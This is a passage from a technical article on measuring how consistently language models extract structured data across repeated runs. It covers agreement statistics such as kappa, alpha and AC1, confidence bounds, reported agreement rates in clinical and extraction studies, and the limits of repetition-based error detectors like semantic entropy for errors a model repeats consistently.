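| Values reworded, same meaning | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.805 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.799 |
| All fields renamed | 0.856 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Nested fields flattened | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.897 | 0.809 |
| Flat fields grouped under a new parent | 0.000 | 0.506 | 0.989 | 0.781 |

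The first two rows average over records with 10% to 100% of the relevant content altered. Tree edit distance stays at 1 in both because the version tested compared only structure.

STED is good at detecting layout changes, which would break software that expects the original layout, but it is much weaker at detecting changed values. Records with a different meaning still scored 0.954, only 0.027 below reworded records and well above records whose fields had harmless new names. The 0.027 gap was larger than for the other measures, but it is still small for extraction. When a provider enforces the schema, field names and layout rarely change between runs, so nearly all the disagreement is in the values.

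### Comparing six models

Wang and colleagues also used STED to compare six models from 2024 and 2025. They included the schema in each prompt and ran each sample ten times at each of nine temperatures, from 0.1 to 0.9. They scored structure and content separately and also calculated an overall score:

| Model | Overall, temperature 0.1 | Overall, temperature 0.9 | Structure, all temperatures | Content, all temperatures |
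|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.717 | 0.581 | 0.999 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 0.595 | 0.570 | 0.946 | 0.459 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.674 | 0.428 | 0.770 | 0.423 |
| Nova Pro | 0.438 | 0.401 | 0.728 | 0.340 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.527 | 0.361 | 0.734 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.334 | 0.829 | 0.289 |

All six models were less consistent at the highest temperature than at the lowest, though Nova Pro was most consistent at 0.2. Structure was more stable than content in every model.

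The content scores are weak evidence about extraction. According to Amazon Science, 50 of the 80 original samples (five of which had parsing errors) involved writing multiple-choice quizzes, and only 30 involved tasks such as pulling data from reports. Two runs can write different quiz questions that are equally good, but if they return different totals for the same invoice, at least one is wrong.

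### Two ways to summarise the similarities

Five runs make ten pairs, and each pair has its own similarity. Wang and colleagues give two formulas for combining them. The first is the mean of all the pairwise similarities, which falls as the outputs become less alike. The second, which they call the consistency score, measures how much the similarities vary:

consistency score = (1 / (1 + 2s))^20

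Here s is the standard deviation of the similarities divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that many values between 0 and 1. If every pair is equally similar, s is 0 and the score is 1, even if the outputs have little in common.

The difference is easy to see with the original four-field invoice. Suppose that two records have a similarity of 1 when all four fields match and 0.75 when their totals differ:

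| Totals in five runs | Pairwise similarities | Mean | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | ten of 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Four the same, one different | six of 1, four of 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.0003 |
| All different | ten of 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Five runs that each return a different total get a perfect consistency score, while a single misread digit in one run brings the score almost to zero. With two runs there is only one similarity, so the formula always gives 1.

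The published model comparison appears to use this second score. Llama's average structure score at each temperature is a multiple of 1/80, as expected if each of the 80 samples scored either 0 or 1. The mean over pairs would have produced more values in between. If one of ten runs had a different structure, 36 of the 45 pairs would still match, so the mean would be at least 0.8, while the consistency score would be close to 0 unless the difference was slight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.999 therefore probably means that it scored 1 on 719 of 720 tests and 0 on the other. Some of those scores of 1 could in principle come from samples whose runs all differed from one another equally.

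A newer function in the code reports both the mean pairwise similarity and the share of runs whose output parsed as JSON. Amazon Science's documentation also includes an older function that returns a "consistency coefficient" without defining it, so users should check which measure they have before comparing it with published results.

The mean is the better summary for comparing prompts or models, but it can hide an error in a long record. If one run in five gets one field wrong in a record of 20 equally weighted fields, the mean is still 0.98. A pipeline that has to find an error such as a wrong total needs the result for each field.

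## Calculating agreement rates, and the rates studies have found

Once a comparison rule has settled which values count as the same, several statistics can summarise the counts of matching values, and they give different numbers. In the invoice example, four runs returned a total of 4,870.00 and one returned 4,810.00. One common statistic gives an agreement rate of 0.8 for that field, and another gives 0.6.

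### Statistics for one field

The simplest statistic is the share of runs that gave the most common value. Here that share is 4/5, or 0.8. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this statistic in *Do LLMs Have Values?* and call it "consistency".

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that gave the same value. Five runs make ten pairs. The four runs that returned 4,870.00 form six matching pairs, and the other four pairs all include run 5 and don't match, so the result is 0.6. If n is the number of runs and n_k is the number that returned value k, the general formula is:

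pairwise agreement = Σ n_k (n_k − 1) / (n (n − 1))

For counts of 4 and 1, this gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20 = 0.6. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used this calculation in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, where six models each tried five times to turn a software requirement into a logical formula.

Entropy measures how widely the values are spread. It uses p̂, the share of runs that returned each value:

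entropy = −Σ p̂ log₂ p̂

For shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. It is 0 when every run agrees and rises as agreement falls. These are the results for every way that five runs can split:

| Counts in five runs | Share of commonest value | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.37 |
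| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.32 |

The share of runs that return the most common value is easy to explain, but it is the same for a 3–2 split as for a 3–1–1 split. It is also too high on average when there are few runs. If a model returns each of two dates half the time, the share of the most common date will average 0.75 over two runs and 0.69 over five, although the true figure is 0.5. Pairwise agreement averages 0.5 in both cases because it estimates the probability that two new runs would match, regardless of the number of runs. This makes it the better choice for comparing tests with different numbers of runs. Entropy tends to be too low when there are few runs, which also makes the model look more consistent than it is.

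Many studies report the share of fields on which every run agreed. Adding runs can only lower this share or leave it unchanged, so the figure means little without the number of runs.

### Correcting for chance

Runs can agree even when the model ignores the document. Suppose a field records whether an invoice is overdue, and the model answers at random, with a 95% chance of "no" and a 5% chance of "yes". Two runs will still match on 90.5% of invoices on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

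Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971 for panels of human raters, subtracts this kind of agreement. Each run takes the place of a rater:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is the pairwise agreement averaged over all documents. P_e is the agreement that would occur if every run drew its answers at random from the pool of all answers given. To calculate it, the analyst finds each value's share of the pool, squares the shares and adds them up. Kappa is 1 if the runs always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that. The model that ignores the invoices would score about 0.

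Kappa can also be close to 0 for a field that hardly varies. For example, a model might extract the currency five times from each invoice in two archives of 100 invoices. The first archive contains only euro invoices, and for two of them a single run returns USD. The second is half euro and half dollar invoices, and a single run returns USD for one euro invoice and EUR for one dollar invoice.

| | All euros | Half euros, half dollars |
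|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement (P) | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Agreement expected by chance (P_e) | 0.992 | 0.500 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.004 | 0.984 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.002 | 0.984 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.992 | 0.984 |

The field is equally stable in both archives. In the first, however, 99.6% of answers are EUR, so two answers drawn at random would match 99.2% of the time. This leaves only 0.8 percentage points for agreement above chance, which is what kappa measures. The low score is correct in a narrow sense, because runs on an archive of euro invoices can't show that the model distinguishes euros from dollars. But a reader could easily conclude from a kappa of −0.004 that the field is unstable.

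Statisticians call the combination of high observed agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which kappa is negative despite high observed agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to subjects that belong to several categories. It recommends checking each category's contribution separately because the paradox can go unnoticed in a single category.

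Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For unordered categories in a large archive, Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same result as Fleiss' kappa. Like kappa, it can be low even when most answers agree, if one category dominates. Unlike kappa, it doesn't need the same number of answers for every document, so it can still use an invoice's four answers if the fifth run failed. It can also weight disagreements by size, which Fleiss' kappa cannot. The usual weight for numbers is the squared difference, so 4,870 against 4,869 counts as 1 and 4,870 against 4,810 counts as 3,600. This weighting suits estimates, such as a severity score that the model assigns to a medical note, better than copied amounts, because a copied total that is one euro off is still wrong.

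Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is small when one value dominates. In the euro archive this estimate is 0.008, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC1 as less sensitive than kappa to rare conditions. It also warns against interpreting AC1 with the verbal scale that researchers often use for kappa, in which scores above 0.8 count as "almost perfect".

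Correcting for chance hardly matters for fields with many possible values. If 1,000 invoices have 1,000 different totals, two random draws match about once in 1,000 tries, and kappa almost equals pairwise agreement. For fields with few values, it is safest to report pairwise agreement, a chance-corrected score and how common each value is.

### From fields to whole records

At a given rate of agreement per field, two runs are less likely to agree on a whole record the more fields it has. If they agree on each field with 98% probability, independently of the others, they agree on all of a 20-field record with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 50 fields the probability is 36%, and with 100 it is 13%. To match on 95% of 20-field records, two runs would need to agree on each field about 99.7% of the time.

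Fields in real records are not independent, because a faint scan can affect many fields at once, and a run that reads the wrong page may get most of a record wrong. If each of 20 fields agrees in 98% of records, the share of records that match completely can range from 60%, when no two disagreements fall in the same record, to 98%, when the disagreements on all fields fall in the same records. The analyst therefore has to count matching records directly.

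An agreement rate averaged over fields doesn't show which fields disagree. With 20 fields, an average of 98% could mean that every field agrees 98% of the time, or that 19 always agree and one agrees only 60% of the time. In the second case, 60% of records match completely, and the developer has only one field to fix.

### What a few runs can establish

Five identical answers are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Let q be the probability that a run returns some value other than the one observed. The probability that k runs in a row all avoid doing so is (1 − q)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound:

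q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Unanimous runs (k) | Upper bound on the chance of another answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five identical totals don't by themselves rule out that the model gives a different total 45% of the time, though such an unstable field may be unlikely. The 45% figure assumes independent runs. If the server stores its first response and returns it four more times, the analyst has only one run.

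Pooling many documents gives a much more precise agreement rate for the archive as a whole. If an analyst runs 1,000 invoices five times each and all five totals match on 950 of them, the 95% interval for the unanimity rate is roughly 94% to 96%. The rate for each individual invoice remains as uncertain as before, though more runs per invoice would narrow its bound.

A confidence interval that covers several fields per document has to account for the correlation between them. A standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of fields per document and ρ is the correlation between fields in the same document. For 200 invoices with 20 fields each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 4,000 fields provide about as much information as 830 independent ones. An interval of plus or minus 0.7 percentage points would widen to about plus or minus 1.5.

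A bootstrap by document avoids estimating the correlation. The program draws 200 invoices at random, with replacement, from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every field and every run of each invoice it draws, then recalculates the agreement. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of records from 80 knee-replacement patients. Each record had 17 yes-or-no labels, and the researchers resampled patients 5,000 times while keeping each patient's labels together. The resulting interval for label accuracy was 93.8% to 95.7%. The simple formula, which treats the 1,360 labels as independent, gives 93.6% to 96.0%. Grouping the labels did not widen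 the interval in this case, but an analyst can't know that in advance.

Resampling can also test how stable a ranking of models is. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, then ranked them again on randomly drawn sets of prompts, using the same set for every model in each draw. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the draws, and the seventh kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in only 27–48%. The ranking did not reliably identify the most consistent model, partly because the leader had results for only three prompts.

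Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one round, so his results also depended on his rule for which results to keep. Under one reasonable rule, 27.6% of the combinations of model and prompt gave identical lists in every run, and under another, 20.5% did. Nobody can now rerun the full study, because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks.

### Rates for yes-or-no fields

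Some of the highest published agreement is for a single yes-or-no field. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether hospital patients had recently lived in a place such as a nursing home. The model returned a JSON record with its answer and reasons. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and ran about 1,017 notes once a day for five days. Fleiss' kappa for the answers was 0.98, and accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 97.9%.

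A high kappa is harder to reach when most answers are the same, so the predominance of "no" answers doesn't explain this one. In the main test, the model answered "yes" for about 9% of notes, so chance would have produced 83% agreement. A kappa of 0.98 therefore implies that two runs matched on about 99.7% of the notes. Two human reviewers who both read 50 of the notes reached a kappa of 0.85, but that figure compares two people rather than one person's repeated readings. The researchers measured consistency only for the answers, not for the written reasons in the same record.

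A final decision can be more consistent across runs than the individual answers that determine it. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, where GPT-4o screened abstracts for a medical review. The model answered a series of yes-or-no questions that determined whether to exclude each paper, such as whether the study lacked participants with depression. The researchers ran 50 random records ten times at temperature 0. Some reasons for exclusion appeared in only some runs, but the decisions to include or exclude did not change, probably because many papers fail on several grounds and losing one reason does not alter the decision.

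They also ran the model ten times on each of 73 papers that belonged in the review, and it wrongly excluded a paper once in 730 attempts. Because those attempts cover only 73 papers, the result is weaker evidence about new papers than 730 attempts on different papers would be.

Ma and colleagues' labels were a little less stable. They used ChatGPT-5.5 through its public website, where they couldn't set or see the temperature, and ran the records of 24 of the 80 patients three times. The labels recorded whether each patient had conditions that might affect the cost of surgery, such as high blood pressure or an infection risk. Pairs of runs agreed on 95.1–96.6% of the 408 labels, and 24 labels (5.9%) changed at least once.

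The overall F1 score barely changed, from 0.893 in the first run to 0.896 in the second and 0.904 in the third. A team that compared only these scores would have missed the 24 changes, because corrections elsewhere offset the new errors in a run. If the labels varied independently and two runs agreed on each label 96% of the time, they would agree on all 17 labels for only about half of the patients.

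### Rates for clinical-trial data

Researchers who compile medical evidence need many kinds of data from each article, so fields can be compared directly. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*. They gave three models 36 clinical trial articles that the working groups for Japanese sepsis treatment guidelines had selected. They ran three sessions, with the repeats two to six weeks after the first. Each session filled 504 cells with background information, such as the study's design and participants, and 208 cells with outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group.

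They defined consistency as the number of concordant outputs divided by the total number of outputs. These are the averages, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Background information | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 76.3% (73.9–78.7) | 44.8% (30.8–58.7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.6% (86.2–93.0) | 65.6% (40.9–90.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% (82.8–99.8) | 56.9% (30.2–83.7) |

All three models were much less consistent on outcomes. Oami and colleagues suggest this is because articles spread outcomes over several tables and sections and report them at several points in time or for subgroups of patients. A model asked for the number of deaths may find one figure for day 28 and another for day 90. The form of the answers may also contribute to the gap, because background information is mostly description, which can be worded differently without changing its meaning, while counts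 of deaths agree only if the numbers are the same.

The outcome intervals are wide because each average covers the trials' five clinical questions, and consistency varied between questions. They are too wide to rank the models on outcomes.

Blank cells also make the outcome figures harder to interpret. In the first session with the standard prompt, Gemini failed to extract 136 of the 208 outcomes, although the articles contained them. If it left many of the same cells blank in later sessions, part of its 56.9% consistency comes from repeated omissions.

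The study used models from 2024 through their public websites, so the researchers couldn't control the temperature or the exact version. The rates may therefore reflect model updates between sessions as well as ordinary sampling. The formula also doesn't specify whether an output counted as concordant when two sessions matched or only when all three did, which can change the rate considerably. If a model gives one value 80% of the time and another 20%, two sessions match 68% of the time, but three match only 52%.

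### Rates for lists

When a field holds a list, runs can differ in which items they include and in the details of each item. A common measure of how much the items from two runs overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that both runs returned divided by the number that at least one of them returned. If one run lists copy paper and envelopes and another lists those two and a delivery charge, the similarity is 2/3.

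Sarkar used this measure for his eight models. The task was to read a prompt written for another AI system and return a JSON list of its parts, such as rules and conditions, each with an identifier. He ran each of the 22 prompts in the first set two to five times. These prompts had explicit markers with the identifiers already written in, so most of the work was copying, but the average similarity still ranged from 0.96 for the most consistent model to 0.39 for gpt-oss-120b. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On the 18 prompts that both gpt-oss models completed, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.77, about twice the 120b version's score. Two Mistral models of very different sizes showed no clear difference.

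Sarkar then gave eleven models 19 real prompt files without markers, and the average similarity was only 0.22. In 15% of the combinations of model and file, the runs had no identifier in common. Ignoring prefixes and punctuation, so that "SECTION_WHEN_TO_USE" and "RULE:WHEN_TO_USE" would count as the same identifier, raised the average only to 0.25. Two runs returned the same number of items just 20% of the time. The comparison with the marked prompts is rough because the models and the content also changed.

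Sarkar sorted the disagreements on the marked prompts by type. Of these, 49% involved a different number of items or a different mix of item types, 31% involved details such as an item's location in the file, and 19% involved items with different names. Normalising names, which helps with vendor fields, would therefore resolve less than a fifth of these disagreements.

Ma and colleagues' second task shows how a stable total can hide an unstable list. The model wrote a checklist of cost topics for a doctor to discuss with each patient. Experts had already decided which topics were necessary, 180 in all for the 24 patients, and reviewers checked how many of them each run covered. The three runs covered 149, 151 and 150. But only 126 topics appeared in all three:

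| Runs that covered the topic | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 126 | 70% |
| Two | 27 | 15% |
| One | 18 | 10% |
| None | 9 | 5% |

A quarter of the topics therefore depended on which run the doctor received. Pairs of runs agreed on 83% of the topics, counting those that both covered and those that both missed. A model that covered 83% of topics at random would agree with itself 72% of the time, so Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the counts in the table, is only 0.40. Some of the variation could have come from the reviewers, who had to decide whether each checklist item matched a topic. But two reviewers agreed on 97.3% of those decisions in the main study, so most of the variation probably came from the model.

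### Rates for written answers

Exact agreement is of little use for a field that holds a few sentences, because two runs will rarely produce the same wording. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (Siebers and Frantz, 2026) used cosine similarity instead. Siebers and Frantz asked DeepSeek-V3 to fill in a table with answers to 44 questions about one published paper on a computer simulation of shop staff. Each answer could be at most 100 words long. They ran the prompt eight times in separate conversations, which gave 28 pairs of runs.

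The average similarity was 0.664. It was 0.921 for the one factual question, which asked for the paper's reference. Questions about what the paper's researchers did, such as which data they used, averaged 0.750. Requests to judge the quality of the reporting averaged 0.586, and questions about why the researchers had made a choice averaged 0.551.

These figures are similarity scores, not agreement rates, so 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers matched. Siebers and Frantz warn that the measure reflects only whether two texts cover the same topics. A low score can come from different phrasing. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025), Wu, Lin and colleagues had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of model responses were in meaning, using ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Automated measures of consistency generally matched the human ratings poorly. The gap between "what" and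 "why" questions could therefore be partly due to wording, since an explanation can take more forms than a description. Siebers and Frantz's study also covered only one paper and one model.

Siebers and Frantz suggest that some of the instability comes from the source papers. The two least consistent questions asked why something was missing or unused, which papers often leave vague. A reviewer could treat widely varying answers as a hint that the document doesn't contain the information.

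### Which fields vary most

Agreement rates are most safely compared within a single study, because a rate from five runs at temperature 0 and a rate from three sessions on a public website measure different things. The contrasts found by Oami, Sarkar, Siebers and their colleagues mostly follow the same pattern. Models give the same answer most often when the document states it in one obvious place. Their answers vary more when they must choose between several plausible values, and still more when they must give reasons or decide how many items to list.

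Zhang and colleagues found a related contrast outside extraction when they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times at a temperature of 0.2. The answers to mathematical problems hardly changed, but more than half of the questions about which emoji suited a tweet got inconsistent answers. Answers can still vary when only one is correct, though. In tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o often changed its answers to college maths questions, even at temperature 0.

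If invoices follow this pattern, the currency and the vendor's name would vary least. The invoice date should vary more, since the page also has a due date, and a list of line items should vary more still. A free-text summary of the payment terms would probably vary the most.

The number of possible answers affects agreement even when the model's uncertainty about the document stays the same. The five runs on the paper supplier's invoice did not all return the same total. If the schema had instead contained only a yes/no field for whether the total was above 4,000 euros, all five would have returned "yes". The agreement rate would have risen from 0.6 to 1, but the model would have been no better at reading the amount.

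## Which errors repetition exposes and which it misses

Runs can agree on a wrong value, as all five did for the date on the paper supplier's invoice. How often this happens depends on how the model's errors are distributed, and it limits how much of the error rate repetition can remove.

### What unanimity proves

Take one field of one document. Write p for the probability that a run returns the right value, and q_w for the probability that it returns a particular wrong value w. Runs are independent, so the probabilities multiply over k runs:

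chance that all k runs are right = p^k

chance that all k runs give the same wrong value = Σ q_w^k

Suppose a field is right 80% of the time and otherwise always takes the same wrong value. Three runs will all be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). They will disagree in the remaining 48% of cases.

Under the unanimity rule, a pipeline accepts a value only if every run gives it. The share of accepted values that are wrong, called the selective error rate, comes from averaging both probabilities over all fields:

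selective error rate = mean of Σ q_w^k / (mean of p^k + mean of Σ q_w^k)

The bottom of the fraction is the coverage, the share of fields that the pipeline accepts.

Suppose an archive has 1,000 fields. The model always gets 940 of them right and always gives the same wrong value for 20. It gets each of the other 40 right 80% of the time, and when it gets one wrong, it always gives the same wrong value for that field. A single run will contain 28 errors on average, 20 from the fields that are always wrong and 8 from the unstable ones.

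| Runs, all agreeing | Right values accepted | Wrong values accepted | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 972.0 | 28.0 | 100% | 2.80% |
| 2 | 965.6 | 21.6 | 98.7% | 2.19% |
| 3 | 960.5 | 20.3 | 98.1% | 2.07% |
| 5 | 953.1 | 20.0 | 97.3% | 2.06% |
| 10 | 944.3 | 20.0 | 96.4% | 2.07% |

Three runs remove 96% of the stochastic errors, reducing them from 8 to 0.32. The overall error rate drops only from 2.8% to 2.1%, because the 20 self-consistent errors remain, as they would under a majority vote. Five runs barely improve on three. With more than five, the rate rises slightly, towards 2.08%, because the extra runs reject correct values from the unstable fields when almost no wrong ones remain.

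A different mix of errors would give a very different result. Suppose another archive has 868 fields that are always right, 130 that are right 80% of the time and two that are always wrong. A single run still contains 28 errors, but accepting only the values on which three runs agree cuts the error rate to 0.3%. Coverage is 93.8%, so the runs agree less often than in the first archive, but the accepted values are far more reliable. An analyst who knew only the accuracy of one run and the agreement rate might well trust the wrong archive.

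### Why errors return to the same fields

In the first archive, all three runs are wrong together on about 20 of every 1,000 fields. If errors were independent between runs, the 2.8% error rate would lead to this on only about one field in 46,000 (0.028 cubed).

Multiplying the average error rate across runs is a mistake, because runs are independent only for a given field. Each run is a fresh draw from that field's distribution, and the distribution differs from field to field. If the first run gets a field wrong, the field is probably one of the 20 hard ones, and the second run will also be wrong 77% of the time (21.6 of 28), compared with 2.8% for a field picked at random.

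*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) measured this clustering in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It ran each of six models three times on 300 images. The task was to follow paths through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs on which images the model got right, measured by Cohen's kappa (a version of kappa for two raters), ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% of cases for the least repetitive model and 74.3% for the most. Chance can't explain these matches, because so many sequences of eight colours are possible.

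### Scattered and concentrated errors

Two fields can have the same error rate but very different chances of a unanimous error. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time on each field. If its wrong answers for the first field are always the same value, three runs will agree on that value 6.4% of the time. If its wrong answers for the second field are split equally among four values, three runs will agree on a wrong value only 0.4% of the time.

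Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem match. For two runs, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is the squared error rate times this index. Althoubi used the index to test whether reasoning before answering makes errors more alike. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so the test changed only that setting within each model. Two sizes of the model answered each problem eight times, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

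In all ten comparisons, the index was higher with reasoning on. For the larger model on the MATH-500 problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. The two settings had failed on different problems, which could have distorted the result, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both had produced at least two errors. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and in all nine the index was still higher with reasoning on.

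Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Switching reasoning on for an extraction job will therefore probably reduce errors, but repetition may expose a smaller proportion of those that remain.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses the same idea to set a threshold for trusting an answer. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than half of the model's total probability of being wrong, any answer with a probability above one half must be right. If the limit is a third, the threshold is also a third. If one answer accounts for all the wrong probability, no level of agreement is proof. When the most common answer was wrong, the median threshold was between 67% and 75%, depending on the model, so half of these cases needed more agreement than that. A pipeline can't calculate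 the threshold for a new document, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

Extraction often resembles the worst case, as with the two dates on the paper supplier's invoice.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known error detector based on repeated sampling is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on written answers. Ordinary entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs, so it can report uncertainty when only the wording varies. Semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning:

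1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A language model or a smaller specialised one compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the probability of each group and then takes the entropy over groups instead of over strings.

The standard version calculates each group's probability from the model's token probabilities. When those aren't available, a simpler version uses each group's share of the answers, and it performed about as well. If three runs return "Halden Paper" and two return "Halden Paper Ltd", the entropy of the raw strings is 0.97 bits. If the program puts both names in one group, the semantic entropy is 0.

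Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct value above a random wrong one. Chance is 0.5. Over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy averaged 0.691.

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are arbitrary and change with details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right one in some samples and a similar but wrong one in others. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

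Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one example, the program separated answers giving "1 October 1998" from an answer giving only "1998" and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Kumar (2026) argues in *Beyond Logprobs* that the method doesn't transfer directly to extracted fields, where a value has to match the answer key exactly or nearly exactly. If exact rules determine which dates and amounts match, the simpler version of semantic entropy becomes the ordinary entropy of the normalised values.

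### Testing detectors on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues measured how badly such detectors fail on self-consistent errors, which they identified by drawing 15 more samples for each wrong answer. The trivia questions came from a collection called TriviaQA and the science questions from one called SciQ. For each of four models, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another, with the same number of wrong answers, in which all the errors varied. These are the AUROCs for semantic entropy:

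| Model | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Most of the AUROC scores for detecting self-consistent errors are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. By definition, a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. A right answer that never varies ties with it, which counts as half a success, and a right answer that varies at all ranks as more doubtful than the error. If 90% of right answers never vary, the AUROC is 0.45. Two of the scores are slightly above 0.5, possibly because the researchers used 15 samples to label the errors but 10 to calculate the entropy.

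Detectors that don't rely on repetition also did worse on self-consistent errors, though for most of them the drop was smaller than for repetition-based detectors. The strongest was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict errors from the numbers a model computes internally while processing text (its hidden states). When trained and tested on the same question set, probes scored 0.86–0.96 on varying errors and 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones.

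Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much less common as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or increased slightly. Similarly, if a new model got the 40 unstable fields right in the archive of 1,000 fields, the error rate of a single run would fall to 2.0%, and repetition would find none of the remaining errors.

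Different models often had different blind spots. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. The researchers used this in a cross-model probe. A second model reads the first model's answer, another probe examines the second model's hidden states, and the program combines the two error scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second model)

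The weight λ in the combined score was chosen on separate validation data. The combined score raised the range for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In one test, with Qwen2.5-7B answering and Qwen2.5-72B checking, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states. The probes need labelled examples and access to hidden states, which commercial services generally don't provide.

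The low overlap may not hold for every pair of models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some of their confident errors. The sample was small, and some of the shared "errors" could come from flawed questions. On one question, every model chose D while the answer key gave B.

All of this evidence comes from question-answering tasks in which models, mostly from 2024, had to recall facts from training. In extraction, the answer is usually in the document, so errors should depend less on false information learned in training and more on the document and the instructions.

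### Newer models and extraction tasks

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) directly measured the split between the two kinds of error in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They gave 18 research articles about how calcium binds to a heart protein to seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model processed every article five times, extracting seven items per experiment, such as the temperature and the strength of the binding.

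Across all models, 76.4% of the items were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. An average run got about 11% of items wrong, so items that were always wrong account for roughly 40% of the errors in a typical run, compared with 71% in the archive of 1,000 fields. Repetition would therefore expose a larger share of the errors here than in the archive. A pipeline that accepted only items on which all five runs matched would have cut its error rate from about 11% to at most 5.4% and held back at least 19% of the items.

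The true figure could be lower than 5.4%, because an item that was wrong in all five runs may not have had the same wrong value each time. The researchers also counted every item for an experiment as wrong if the model found neither of the two binding values. This may help explain why Opus 4.7 scored 0% over five runs on an article where Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%.

When every run gives the same value and that value contradicts the answer key, the error may be in the key. Romanov and colleagues found several errors in their reference data, including a wrong conversion factor, because almost all the models' outputs differed from the data at the same points.

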